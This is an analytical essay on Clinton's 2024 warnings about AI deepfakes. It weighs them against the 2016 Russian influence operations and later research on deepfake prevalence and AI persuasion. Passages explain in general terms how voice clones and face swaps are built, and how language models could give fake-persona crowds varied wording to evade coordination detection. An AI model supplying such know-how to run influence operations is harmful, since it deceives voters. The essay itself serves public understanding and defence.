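# Hillary Clinton's warnings on AI deepfakes and disinformation in the 2024 elections

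## What Clinton said in 2024

Hillary Clinton, a former senator and Secretary of State, was the Democratic candidate who lost the 2016 US presidential election to Donald Trump. In 2024 she warned that generative AI would give people who spread political falsehoods far better tools than her enemies had in 2016, and she asked governments and technology companies to act. She spoke partly as a target of such falsehoods and partly as an academic. She was a professor of international and public affairs at Columbia University and chaired the faculty advisory board of its Institute of Global Politics, which she had helped to start.

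People use these terms loosely. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a prompt or from examples. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A cheap fake is deceptive material made without AI, by editing real footage, giving it a false caption or hiring an actor. Misinformation is false or misleading material, whatever the intent of the people spreading it, and disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. The distinction is hard to draw in practice, because a story can start as disinformation and then spread through people who believe it.

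### The Columbia event

Clinton's fullest statement came on 28 March 2024, at an afternoon of talks on AI and elections that the Institute of Global Politics ran with Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute. The talks were prompted by that year's elections, in which roughly 2 billion voters in 80 countries would go to the polls, according to the institute's *IGP and Aspen Digital Summit Addresses Threat of AI on Global Elections* (2024).

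Aspen Digital's agenda lists Clinton in four roles that afternoon. She sat on the opening panel with Věra Jourová, the European Commission's vice-president for values and transparency, and Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist who runs the news site Rappler. Gillian Tett of the *Financial Times* moderated. Clinton then moderated a panel on the coming US elections, interviewed former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt by video link, and gave the closing remarks.

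Published versions of her remarks differ slightly. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript on Aspen Digital's website, and it contains errors, such as giving Ressa's "90 hate messages" an hour as 908 messages. The Record's *Hillary Clinton* quotes her calling AI and deepfakes a "totally different type of threat", but the transcript, Fox News and Digiday's *Hillary Clinton and Google's Eric Schmidt both suggest Section 230 reform* (2024) all have "level", which is almost certainly right. Fox News also put "look primitive" in quotation marks when it summarised her warning, but she said "what they did to me was primitive."

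Tett began by asking Clinton how alarmed she was about the coming elections. "Anybody who's not worried is not paying attention," Clinton answered. She said people were already planning how to interfere with and distort elections in the United States and around the world, but she did not say who they were or how she knew. She then described her own experience.

Clinton traced Vladimir Putin's efforts to take her down to the autumn of 2011, when as Secretary of State she said that Russians deserved better than the fraudulent parliamentary elections they had just had. Tens of thousands of people protested in Moscow, St Petersburg and elsewhere, and Putin publicly blamed her. She said his efforts intensified during the 2016 campaign, and that neither she nor her staff understood what was going on. If the memes, stories and videos had stayed on what she called the dark web, perhaps a couple of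 hundred thousand people would have paid attention, but the material "jumped into how we communicate" and appeared in Facebook feeds. In her judgement it worked, because there are people today who think she did terrible things after seeing it on the internet.

Clinton then compared the 2016 videos with AI. She said their makers had used women who looked like her and kept the lookalike's back to the camera so that nobody would find them out. In the terms above, that is a cheap fake with an actor. Generative AI needs neither the actor nor the camera angle: "Now they can just go ahead, they can take me." Clinton considered this a different level of threat because a viewer could no longer tell whether the video was true. Her claim is about how well viewers can detect a fake, not how many fakes there would be or how many votes they could move.

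She also said that somebody was already practising on her likeness, because so much footage of her exists. This is her most specific factual claim about AI and the least supported. She attributed it to unnamed "students and experts", and neither she nor anyone else at the event gave an example. It is also unclear who was doing the practising. Clinton said only "they", which The Washington Times (2024) took to mean America's adversaries, while The Record wrote more vaguely of people using AI for undemocratic purposes. The decades of public video of her make such experiments plausible but don't show that they took place.

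Jourová described herself as under permanent attack online and had closed her Facebook account because of it, yet she said she had "no complaint" about AI. The only case she could recall was a picture that gave her the body of the video-game heroine Lara Croft, which she had rather liked. She then took the joke back, because people were using the same technique to do real harm to girls and women.

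Ressa called for the end of Section 230, the 1996 US provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Clinton agreed because of what she thought had gone wrong in 2016. She said a small handful of people in St Petersburg or Moldova might be "lighting the fire", but "because of the algorithms, everybody gets burned." She was describing amplification, the extra reach that a platform's ranking software gives to a post.

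### The question to OpenAI

Clinton's four guests on the US elections panel were Michael Chertoff, a former Secretary of Homeland Security; Jocelyn Benson, Michigan's Secretary of State; Dara Lindenbaum of the Federal Election Commission; and Anna Makanju, then vice-president of global affairs at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Clinton opened by saying that other states were joining in election interference because it appeared to have worked for Russia, and that the worry now was that they would use AI.

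Chertoff's reply went further than anything Clinton had said. He argued that AI lets a propagandist write a different message for each recipient and still reach millions, so an extreme claim can reach the people it will persuade without repelling everyone else. He feared an attempt to discredit the whole system of elections more than an attempt to help one candidate. He also worried that people who have heard about deepfakes may dismiss real evidence of wrongdoing, which benefits corrupt leaders. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. Vivian Schiller, who heads Aspen Digital, had raised a similar fear in her welcome. Clinton came close to it with her remark about not knowing what is true, but her examples were all of people believing something false.

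Clinton called 2024 "the ground zero year" when she turned to Makanju. She was making a point about timing rather than predicting disaster, since 2024 had the biggest elections around the world since tools like ChatGPT had appeared. She then asked Makanju, an executive at a company that made such tools, whether she agreed with the others about the dangers and whether the panel was overstating or understating them. This was the only time that afternoon that Clinton invited someone to tell her the alarm was excessive.

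Makanju did not choose between the two. She said that society was "much more prepared" than before earlier elections, and she could compare, having worked on Russia at the White House in 2016, when nobody was holding panels like this one. She went on to call deepfakes a very serious concern. Most of her evidence for the better preparation came from OpenAI's own conduct:

- The company had decided not to open-source GPT-2, an early text generator, because it could see how people might use it to interfere with elections.
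- Its image generator, DALL-E, did not allow users to make pictures of real people, politicians in particular.
- It was adopting C2PA, a digital signature that news organisations and camera makers were also taking up, so that journalists and platforms could recognise AI-made content. This is a form of provenance marking, which means attaching a signed record or hidden mark to a file to show where it came from.
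- Its investigators had recently removed several state actors who were using its tools.

She added that nobody could use OpenAI's tools to connect a chatbot to voters in the way Chertoff had described.

Makanju's answer was reasonable, but Clinton had asked how great the danger was, and Makanju described the defences against it, chiefly those of one company with an obvious interest in the matter. DALL-E's ban on pictures of politicians does not stop a forger who uses other software. Makanju partly conceded this. She said that the signature was not a complete solution, and that AI companies and social media companies had to work together because the former generate content and the latter distribute it. Clinton did not press her. She asked all four guests what governments and companies should do, and ended the panel by urging them to cooperate before November, because "if we don't try, we know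 what's going to happen."

Schmidt was more pessimistic than Makanju, though he had a later date in mind. He described a demonstration in which the user invents a stereotypical voter, then asks an AI to write a program that generates 500 variants of that voter, of different ages, races and sexes, all speaking for the same cause. Platforms would find it very hard to detect that these people were fake. He expected the problem to grow much worse over the next few years, possibly by November 2024 and certainly by the following election cycle. In her closing remarks, Clinton agreed with him that things would "just get worse and worse", extending her warning beyond the 2024 vote.

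### The autumn of 2024

Clinton returned to disinformation several times as the US election approached. AI had largely dropped out of what she said.

On 16 September she appeared on MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show*, twelve days after federal prosecutors filed an indictment accusing two Russians of paying right-wing American influencers. Tereszcuk (2024), in *Fact Check*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, quotes the relevant passages at length, and Clinton does not mention AI in them. She said that the Russians had become more sophisticated since 2015 and 2016 and that the state broadcaster RT was an arm of Russian intelligence. She also said that charging Americans who took part in such propaganda, civilly or in some cases criminally, would be a better deterrent than indicting Russians who would almost never stand trial.

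A 19-second clip of the interview then spread on X with a caption saying that she wanted to jail Americans for posting "misinformation". The German broadcaster DW's *Fact check* (2024) rated the claim false because she had been talking about people paid by Russia. By then the clip had more than 68 million views. Her phrasing left some room for confusion. She had spoken of Americans getting $400,000 a week or $100,000 a podcast to repeat Kremlin propaganda, but she then complained of Republicans in Congress who "parrot Russian talking points". She did not mention the money again when she discussed charges, but she never proposed punishing people for posting false things in general. The clip fits the definition of a cheap fake fairly well, since it combined a short cut of real footage with a misleading caption and used no AI.

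In an interview broadcast on 27 September on *Firing Line* with Margaret Hoover, given in full in PBS's *Hillary Clinton* (2024), Clinton cited alerts from US intelligence agencies that the Russians were interfering again and were "more sophisticated than they were in 2016". She said Iran was active too and China was using TikTok. She expected a "full court press in October" to distort who Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, was and what she had done. Such stories, she said, start online, often on the dark web, then pro-Trump outlets pick them up, and then the rest of the press reports on them because they have become stories. Her example was "Pizzagate", a rumour about a Washington pizzeria that NewsNation's *Hillary Clinton* (2024) describes as baseless. She discussed disinformation in general and did not mention AI, even when she called the Russians more sophisticated.

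On 5 October she appeared on CNN's *Smerconish* (2024), mostly to discuss her memoir, *Something Lost, Something Gained*. When the conversation turned to children, who she thought were addicted to social media, she again called for the repeal of Section 230. She said lawmakers had given platforms immunity because they saw them as "just pass-throughs", a view that had proved too simple. If companies do not moderate what appears on their sites, she said, "we lose total control." She listed psychological damage, child pornography and threats of violence as harms. That part of the interview did not cover AI or election disinformation.

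### Her case as an argument

Clinton never set out her case step by step. Taken together, her remarks amount to this:

- **Premise 1:** The operation against her in 2016 worked, although its means were crude.
- **Premise 2:** Generative AI removes the limits of those means.
- **Premise 3:** Platforms spread such material and bear no liability for it.
- **Conclusion:** The law and the practice of companies must therefore change.

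The claim about generative AI rests almost entirely on what Clinton said at Columbia. The limits she thought AI removed were the need for a lookalike and the chance that a viewer would spot the trick. Chertoff and Schmidt suggested that AI also removes limits of scale, by tailoring messages or inventing crowds of voters, and she accepted the idea.

Clinton's argument for changing the law does not depend wholly on AI. If crude methods already worked in 2016 and platforms are still not liable for the disinformation they carry, there is a case for reform even if deepfakes never have much effect. On CNN, she argued for repealing Section 230 without mentioning deepfakes. Generative AI adds a reason to act before the 2024 elections.

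## The comparison with 2016

Clinton's first premise was that the operation against her in 2016 was crude and that it worked. Her comparison with AI depends on both claims, because better tools would add less to an already skilful operation, and an improved version of a failed one would be less frightening.

### The quarrel with Putin

Clinton traced Putin's campaign against her to 2011, when she criticized Russia's parliamentary election and he blamed her for the protests that followed. In Aspen Digital's transcript, she says the protests had "literally nothing to do with me" but "totally freaked out Putin", who had announced before the vote that he would return as president.

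The quarrel gives Putin a plausible motive, but Clinton's claim that his efforts against her began with it is an inference. Special counsel Robert Mueller's *Report On The Investigation Into Russian Interference In The 2016 Presidential Election* (2019) dates the first Russian social media operations against the United States to 2014. They began as a general effort to undermine the American electoral system and had become a campaign for Trump and against Clinton by early 2016.

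A former employee dated the attacks on Clinton somewhat earlier. He spoke to the Russian channel Dozhd (TV Rain), which called him "Maxim", in an interview summarised in Meduza's *An ex St. Petersburg ‘troll’ speaks out* (2017). He said that two years before the vote, managers were already telling staff to remind Americans of her wealth, her husband's legacy and her scandals. The same operation also attacked the Republicans Ted Cruz, Marco Rubio and Jeb Bush, so a grudge against Clinton cannot have been its only motive.

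### Fake Americans

Mueller found that Russia interfered mainly through two operations, run by different organisations. The first was an influence operation, an organised and usually concealed effort to shape a population's opinions. The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company funded by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, carried it out. Its employees posed as Americans and ran Facebook groups for Black activists, Muslims, Tea Party conservatives and opponents of immigration, among others. They also bought advertisements and persuaded real Americans to hold rallies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) concluded that the agency acted at the Kremlin's direction to harm Clinton's chances and support Trump.

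Facebook estimated that the agency's posts went directly into the feeds of about 29 million people, and that 126 million may have received something from the agency's pages once likes and shares are counted. Those figures don't measure how many people read the posts. They also cover posts from January 2015 to August 2017, and the agency became more active after the election. The company found about 120,000 more posts on Instagram but did not estimate their audience. Twitter identified 3,814 of the agency's accounts and notified about 1.4 million people who may have been in contact with them. Those accounts sent about 176,000 tweets in the ten weeks before the vote, and Twitter classed 8.4% of them as related to the election.

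Only about 7% of the agency's Facebook posts named Clinton or Trump. The 1,777 that named Clinton drew over 1.7 million likes, comments and other interactions. The committee warned against reading too much into such counts, because operators used harmless posts to win an audience for the occasional political one. Its example was "Army of Jesus", a Facebook page with more than 216,000 followers. For days the page posted only religious encouragement. On 1 November 2016 it posted a claim that Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it resumed its religious posts.

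None of this required much technology, but it was more sophisticated than "primitive" suggests. The committee called the agency's work "vastly more complex and strategic" than people had first understood. Maxim said the foreign desk had about 200 employees, who worked 12-hour shifts, took lessons on American tax policy and gun politics, and checked one another's grammar. Managers fined people for crude abuse. Clinton herself told the Columbia audience that the material had entered social media in a "very clever way".

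Associated Press' *Insiders Russia troll farm even zanier than indictment says* (2018) describes some of the agency's clumsier work. On its popular Heart of Texas page, the agency wished for Clinton's imprisonment with the words "may the god this dream come true". Its staff also made a video of a supposed American soldier shooting a Koran, but the uniform was wrong and the man's accent was almost impenetrable. The agency was good at choosing audiences and building false identities, but often bad at English and video. Clinton's word "primitive" fits the English and the video, which are also what generative AI can most obviously improve.

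### Stolen emails

The second operation was a hack-and-leak by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In a hack-and-leak, the attacker steals genuine documents and publishes them to harm their owner.

In March 2016 GRU officers began sending Clinton's staff emails that appeared to come from trusted senders but were designed to give the officers access to the recipients' accounts. Campaign chairman John Podesta was among the victims. In April the officers used a stolen password to enter the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee's network, and from there they reached the Democratic National Committee's. They took hundreds of thousands of documents in all. They passed some to WikiLeaks and published others through two invented identities, DCLeaks and Guccifer 2.0, a supposed lone Romanian hacker.

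Much of the leaks' effect came from their timing. On 6 July, WikiLeaks asked Guccifer 2.0 for anything related to Clinton within two days, because the Democratic convention was approaching and it expected her to win over Bernie Sanders's supporters there. WikiLeaks published more than 20,000 emails and other documents on 22 July, three days before the convention opened. It released the first Podesta emails on 7 October, less than an hour after the release of a recording in which Trump talked about women in graphic terms. WikiLeaks then published 33 batches by 7 November, the day before the election, including the text of private speeches Clinton had given.

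This half of the Russian effort fits her comparison badly. The GRU lied about who was releasing the documents, but the emails Clinton's colleagues had written were genuine, so better software for making fakes would not have improved them. At Columbia she compared AI with the memes, stories and videos about her and left out the leaks, which may have been more damaging.

### The woman with her back to the camera

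Clinton's most vivid example of how crude the 2016 disinformation was involved a lookalike whom video makers had to film from behind. Mueller's findings partly support the story. He found that in early 2015 employees on the agency's American desk made a purported adult film involving Clinton and published it on pornographic websites. The U.S. Department of Justice (2019) redacted that sentence, which is in a footnote, when it first released the findings in April 2019. A later, less redacted release included it.

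Before that, the story relied on Alan Baskaev, who worked at the agency from November 2014 to April 2015 and spoke to TV Rain. According to The Daily Beast's *Russia’s Troll Factory Made ‘Hillary Clinton’ Sex Tape, Ex-Worker Claims*, he said that the makers hired a woman who looked like Clinton and a Black man, and thought they had a sensation. Baskaev thought it was ridiculous and said "no one will believe that". The Associated Press reported that the man was meant to be Barack Obama, but it could not confirm the story and called the attempt abortive. Mueller's footnote settles the dispute over whether such a film came out. It lists Aslanov, whom Baskaev had identified as head of the American department, among those involved, but does not mention a lookalike.

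Several parts of Clinton's version remain unsupported. She spoke of "all kinds of videos", while the investigators and the former employee describe one. Neither Mueller nor Baskaev mentions a woman who kept her back to the camera, so Clinton is the only source for that detail. The agency also paid a Florida woman more than $1,000 to attend two rallies dressed as Clinton in a prison jumpsuit, but nobody was supposed to mistake her for the candidate.

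The film is also weak evidence that the operation worked. It appeared on pornographic sites more than a year before the election, and nobody has shown that it changed any voter's mind. Clinton could reply that this is her point, since a convincing version might have done better, but the agency reached its large audiences without one.

"Pizzagate" shows the same difficulty more clearly. In late October 2016, a rumour that Clinton and other Democrats had ties to a child sex-trafficking ring at a Washington pizzeria spread from message boards to social media, according to NewsNation. Alex Jones's outlet InfoWars then took it up. *The New York Times* published the first article debunking it about a month after it reached Facebook. A North Carolina man who believed the rumour drove to the restaurant with a loaded AR-15 rifle and a revolver. Customers and staff fled, and he fired into a door. In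 2017 a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

Clinton told the story in 2024 as an example of what disinformation can do. It serves that purpose well but does little to illustrate what better fakes would add, because the gunman acted on a written accusation about children who did not exist, without needing a convincing video. One case cannot show how often rumours lead to violence, but this one shows that they can cause serious harm without realistic media.

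### What "it worked" could mean

Clinton said that the operation worked, but she did not say what it had achieved. She might have meant that it reached many people, that they believed what they saw, that some changed their votes, or that it decided the election. There is good evidence that it reached many people, if that means only that the material appeared in their feeds.

Clinton's own evidence was that people believed the false stories about her. Some surely did, but it is much harder to know how many of them got the stories from Russians, since Americans were making similar accusations throughout the campaign.

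*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2023) is the most direct test of the effect on votes. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users three times between April and October 2016, then asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected the tweets from every account each person followed, about 1.2 billion in all, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign governments. They could then compare changes in each person's views with the number of Russian posts in that person's feed.

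One percent of respondents accounted for 70% of all exposure to the Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Even in the last month, when the agency was busiest, the average respondent received about four Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Most of the Russian posts reached respondents through ordinary users' retweets.

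Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their ideology, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their vote. Compared with no exposure, they estimated a change in Trump's vote of minus 0.18 percentage points (90% interval, minus 1.15 to plus 0.78). They compared this with his 0.77-point win in Wisconsin, which they wrongly called his closest victory. Michigan and Pennsylvania were closer, but the comparison is still useful because Clinton needed all three states. The top of the interval is about the size of the Wisconsin margin, but only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even that shift would have been much smaller across the whole electorate.

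This is good evidence against a large effect from Twitter, though it leaves important gaps:

- **Exposure was not random.** The researchers could compare people with their earlier selves, but they could not rule out other differences between those who received Russian posts and those who did not. Nor could they tell which posts anyone had actually read.
- **The heavily exposed were mostly committed Republicans.** The agency aimed at Black Americans more than at any other group, and some of its Facebook pages told them not to vote. A result that depends mainly on strong Republicans on Twitter says little about whether that worked.
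- **The surveys did not ask about particular falsehoods.** Someone could come to believe that Clinton was a criminal without changing position on tariffs or switching from one candidate to the other. Clinton's claim about belief therefore remains largely untested.
- **The study did not cover the stolen emails.** Most voters would have met those through the news rather than through a Russian account.

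Eady and colleagues also raise the possibility that the campaign's largest effect came from convincing Americans that it had succeeded. If so, the campaign worked partly because people believe it did, and prominent politicians who repeat that claim may add to the distrust that the Russians wanted.

The best-known argument that Russia helped decide the election is *Cyberwar* (2018), by Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania. Jamieson reasoned from earlier research on how messages and news coverage affect voters, and from how closely the Russian material matched Trump's electoral needs, rather than from a survey linked to people's feeds. Trump had to turn out conservative Christians and veterans, while Clinton had to keep Black voters and former Sanders supporters, and the agency's accounts targeted all four groups. Jamieson argued that the stolen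 emails also mattered because they changed what journalists covered in October and what moderators asked in the debates. Clinton lost the presidency by fewer than 80,000 votes across three states, so a small effect in the right places would have been enough to change the result. Jamieson presented her conclusion as probable rather than proven.

Eady and colleagues' results weaken her case about trolls, at least on Twitter, but do not address her case about the emails. That case is plausible, given how long the leaks ran and how well WikiLeaks timed them, but the effect may never be possible to measure. News of the emails reached almost everyone, which leaves no comparable group of voters who missed it. The leaks' effect is also hard to separate from that of the FBI's announcement in late October that it was reviewing more emails connected with its investigation of Clinton. If Russia did swing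 the election, it most likely did so through a month of news about real documents, to which a deepfake would have added nothing.

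## Whether AI deepfakes were a greater threat in 2024

Clinton's second premise was that generative AI removes the limits her opponents faced in 2016. At Columbia she spoke mostly about how realistic AI fakes are. AI can also make fakes cheaper, tailor them to particular audiences and let one person produce thousands. The evidence is much stronger for some of these four changes than for others.

### Cloning a face and a voice

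A voice clone starts with a recording of the target. One neural network converts the recording into a list of numbers describing the voice, including its pitch, timbre and accent. A second network uses those numbers and a typed script to predict a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech would have at each frequency from moment to moment. A third turns the spectrogram into sound. A minute of the target's speech can be enough because the first network was trained on thousands of other speakers.

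Early face-swapping programs needed hundreds or thousands of pictures of an actor and of the target. The forger trained one network to compress these faces into a code for expression, pose and lighting, and two others, one for each person, to rebuild a face from the code. When the forger fed the actor's code into the target's network, that network produced the target's face with the actor's expression. Lip-syncing is easier, because the forger keeps real footage and has the software redraw only the mouth to match a new soundtrack. More recent generators can build a whole clip from a photograph and a written prompt.

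Someone had already faked Clinton a year before the Columbia event. In a clip that circulated in the spring of 2023, she appears to call Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, "just the kind of guy this country needs". Forgers usually make such clips by laying a cloned voice over a real interview and syncing the lips to it, and Clinton's decades on television give them plenty of interviews to choose from. The OECD's *Botshit deepfake video of Hillary Clinton sparks AI misinformation concerns*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the clip as harm that has already happened, on the grounds that it misled voters. The entry names no voter who believed the clip, and a Clinton endorsement of DeSantis was so unlikely that many viewers must have guessed it was fake.

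The same archive also helps people detect fakes. *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019), by Shruti Agarwal, Hany Farid and colleagues, included Clinton as one of its five politicians. The researchers measured 20 movements of the face and head in genuine videos and calculated how strongly each pair was correlated, which gives 190 numbers for every ten-second clip. A classifier trained only on genuine clips could then flag clips that did not match the person's usual patterns of movement. The method is less reliable in settings that differ from the training videos, because people move differently in a formal speech than in a relaxed interview. A large archive also lets fact-checkers find the original footage behind a lip-synced clip.

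By 2024, forgers no longer needed a large archive of footage to imitate someone, but this kind of detector still needed one to work. Clinton had such an archive, so she was better protected than her remarks suggest, and much better protected than a county election clerk with a single video online.

### What Microsoft and Meta were seeing

Clint Watts, who led Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, made a similar point on a later panel that afternoon. He doubted that a deepfake of a presidential candidate would "change the world", because people know how candidates look and talk. He worried more about a fake of a poll worker. According to Aspen Digital's transcript, he predicted that some of the year's fakes would be deep but "most will be shallow", and that the simplest would spread furthest.

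His team tracked Russian, Iranian and Chinese operations and found that the most effective recent Russian technique was putting a real news organisation's logo on a picture, which could bring millions of views or shares. Several deepfake videos about Ukraine and various elections had not spread widely, partly because crowds on public platforms quickly recognised old footage. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian use of the logo tactic grew 850 percent in a year.

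Watts thought audio deepfakes were a bigger danger than video because a voice takes less data to clone than a face, and a listener has no gait or background to check. He was also concerned about deepfakes encountered in private, where nobody else is there to challenge them. Later research supports his concern about audio. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time.

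David Agranovich, who directed threat disruption at Meta, said his company had removed about 250 influence operations. Sophisticated state actors mostly used cheap fakes, such as photoshopped pictures or footage from some other event. Scammers and spammers were the ones using deepfakes and generated text. They move fast because they want money, and he expected governments to copy them in time. Both men worked for companies with a stake in the subject, but they had better data than Clinton on what propagandists were doing. Neither thought the situation would last, and Watts reminded the audience that it was only March.

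### Three cases

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. State investigators estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 people got the call. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording from a magician, Paul Carpenter, who told NBC News that it took him less than 20 minutes to make and cost a dollar. Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, won easily on write-in votes, but nobody knows how many recipients stayed at home. The case is good evidence that AI had made it cheaper to imitate a voice convincingly, although a decent impressionist could have recorded the same message for not much more.

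The Slovak case is the one people most often cite as a deepfake that swung an election. Just before the vote of 30 September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. Slovak law bans campaigning in the last two days before a vote, which made the recording harder to answer. Robert Fico's party, Smer, then beat Šimečka's by about five points. At Columbia, Gillian Tett said that AI had manipulated the vote "seemingly successfully".

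Dominika Hajdu of GLOBSEC, a think tank founded in Bratislava, gave the same audience a less dramatic account. She said the recording spread from Telegram to Facebook, where it got thousands of shares, but it was "quite a lousy audio" and Fico's side was already ahead. The result looked like a late reversal because two exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia in front, but the recording cannot explain the gap between those polls and the count, since exit pollsters question people who have already voted. De Nadal and Jančárik argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024) that the attention to the recording has hidden older causes, such as politicians who spread falsehoods themselves and low trust in institutions. The recording may have moved some votes, but there is no good evidence that it moved enough to change the result.

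In September 2024 Microsoft traced a video about Kamala Harris to a Russian group it calls Storm-1516. In it, an actor hired by the group falsely claims that Harris hit her with a car in San Francisco in 2011 and drove away. The group published the story through a fake local television station's website, and the video got millions of views. The group used the same method that Clinton had called primitive, although eight years had passed and generative AI was freely available. Storm-1516 also spread a false accusation of misconduct against Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Nobody has shown that either story changed the vote.

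### Counting the fakes

In September 2024 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence called AI an "accelerant" of foreign influence operations but "not yet a revolutionary influence tool". It said Russia had produced the most AI content about the election. Its analysts could draw on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check, but they assessed only foreign actors and were writing more than a month before the vote.

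Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms around major elections that year. The figure covers elections in the United States, India and Indonesia and for the European Parliament, among others. It leaves out anything fact-checkers did not examine, as well as private WhatsApp messages, and it counts each item equally regardless of how many people saw it. Meta, which makes generative AI and runs the platforms, also had reason to welcome a low number.

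Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral fakes in the 2024 British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Their search for viral cases would have missed fakes that stayed local or private. The institute's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (Stockwell et al., 2024) found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the result of the American election, though it noted that there was little data. It also found that AI content had amplified existing falsehoods and inflamed political arguments.

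Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *WIRED*'s database of election deepfakes. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they concluded that half had no deceptive purpose. Some Venezuelan journalists, for instance, had used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. For each deceptive case, they estimated the cost of making a similar fake without AI and found that it was usually low. They argue that false stories spread because people want to believe them, so improving the supply of fakes makes little difference.

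That is the most direct challenge to Clinton's premise, and I think it largely succeeds for single fakes, since hiring one actor is cheap. It works less well for fakes in large numbers, because hiring a thousand actors to play a thousand voters is expensive. The database also contained only cases that journalists had noticed.

### Why a low count does not settle it

To swing a national election, a deepfake would probably have to reach millions of people, and fact-checkers miss few things that so many people see. The counts are therefore decent evidence that no single deepfake decided the 2024 American election. They are much weaker evidence about smaller-scale fakes, such as a call to 20,000 voters in a close district or a recording passed between friends on WhatsApp. They also omit the most convincing fakes, because a fake is counted only if someone recognises it. Measuring an effect would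 require comparing people who had seen a deepfake with similar people who had not, and none of the researchers did this.

The liar's dividend, which Chertoff and Schiller had both feared at Columbia, does not require anyone to believe a fake. Trump clearly tried to exploit it in August 2024, when he falsely claimed that Harris had used AI to invent the crowd that met her plane near Detroit. Thousands of people had been there, along with news photographers.

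Whether a politician benefits from calling a real scandal misinformation seems to depend on the kind of evidence. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno describe five experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults learned of real scandals and then of the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The false denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had watched it on video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before most people had seen a good AI video, and trust in video may have fallen since.

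### Persuasion and invented people

Chertoff and Schmidt worried more about targeting and volume than about faked faces, and research since 2024 bears more directly on those concerns. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point to its effect. Including more factual claims helped much more, and the most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. This counts against Chertoff's idea that AI's advantage lies in sending each voter a different message. He also feared that an extreme claim tailored to some voters would no longer repel everyone else, but the experiments did not test that.

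Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), ran a similar experiment before the 2024 US election. A chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The effects were around 10 points in Canada and Poland. These effects are large by the standards of political advertising, and they came from text conversations with chatbots that were not disguised as humans. But a campaign would have difficulty getting voters to sit through the conversation. The study's participants had agreed to take part, whereas only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the election, according to a Pew survey cited by Bode and Groome in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026).

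Schmidt feared that propagandists could use chatbots disguised as voters to reach real ones. He described software inventing 500 people who all supported one cause. Yasmin Green, who ran Google's Jigsaw unit, said at the same event that such accounts already existed. Jigsaw supplies software for moderating comment sections, and its clients were seeing synthetic users who sold nothing and spread no disinformation. Green thought these accounts were building up a human-looking history for later use. They might matter because many of the young people Jigsaw interviewed read the comments before the article to find out whether the article was fake.

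An experiment on Reddit showed how hard such users can be to notice. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a debating forum, some in the voices of invented people such as a trauma counsellor. Reddit blocked some of the accounts, but the forum's volunteer moderators learned of the experiment in 2025 only because the researchers told them. According to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation.

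Investigators often identify crowds of fake accounts by their coordination. Ethan Tu of Taiwan AI Labs described accounts in Taiwan's 2024 election that appeared and disappeared together, and videos that told the same story in front of different backgrounds. A language model can remove some of those clues by giving each account its own wording and posting schedule. Of the four changes, volume is the one where AI most clearly offers something a hired actor cannot, but no one knows how many such crowds operated in 2024.

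### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns hardly used AI in their advertising in 2024. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cites Poynter's finding that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, which implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the 2026 ads. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads by mid-October, including some that used AI only in part. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

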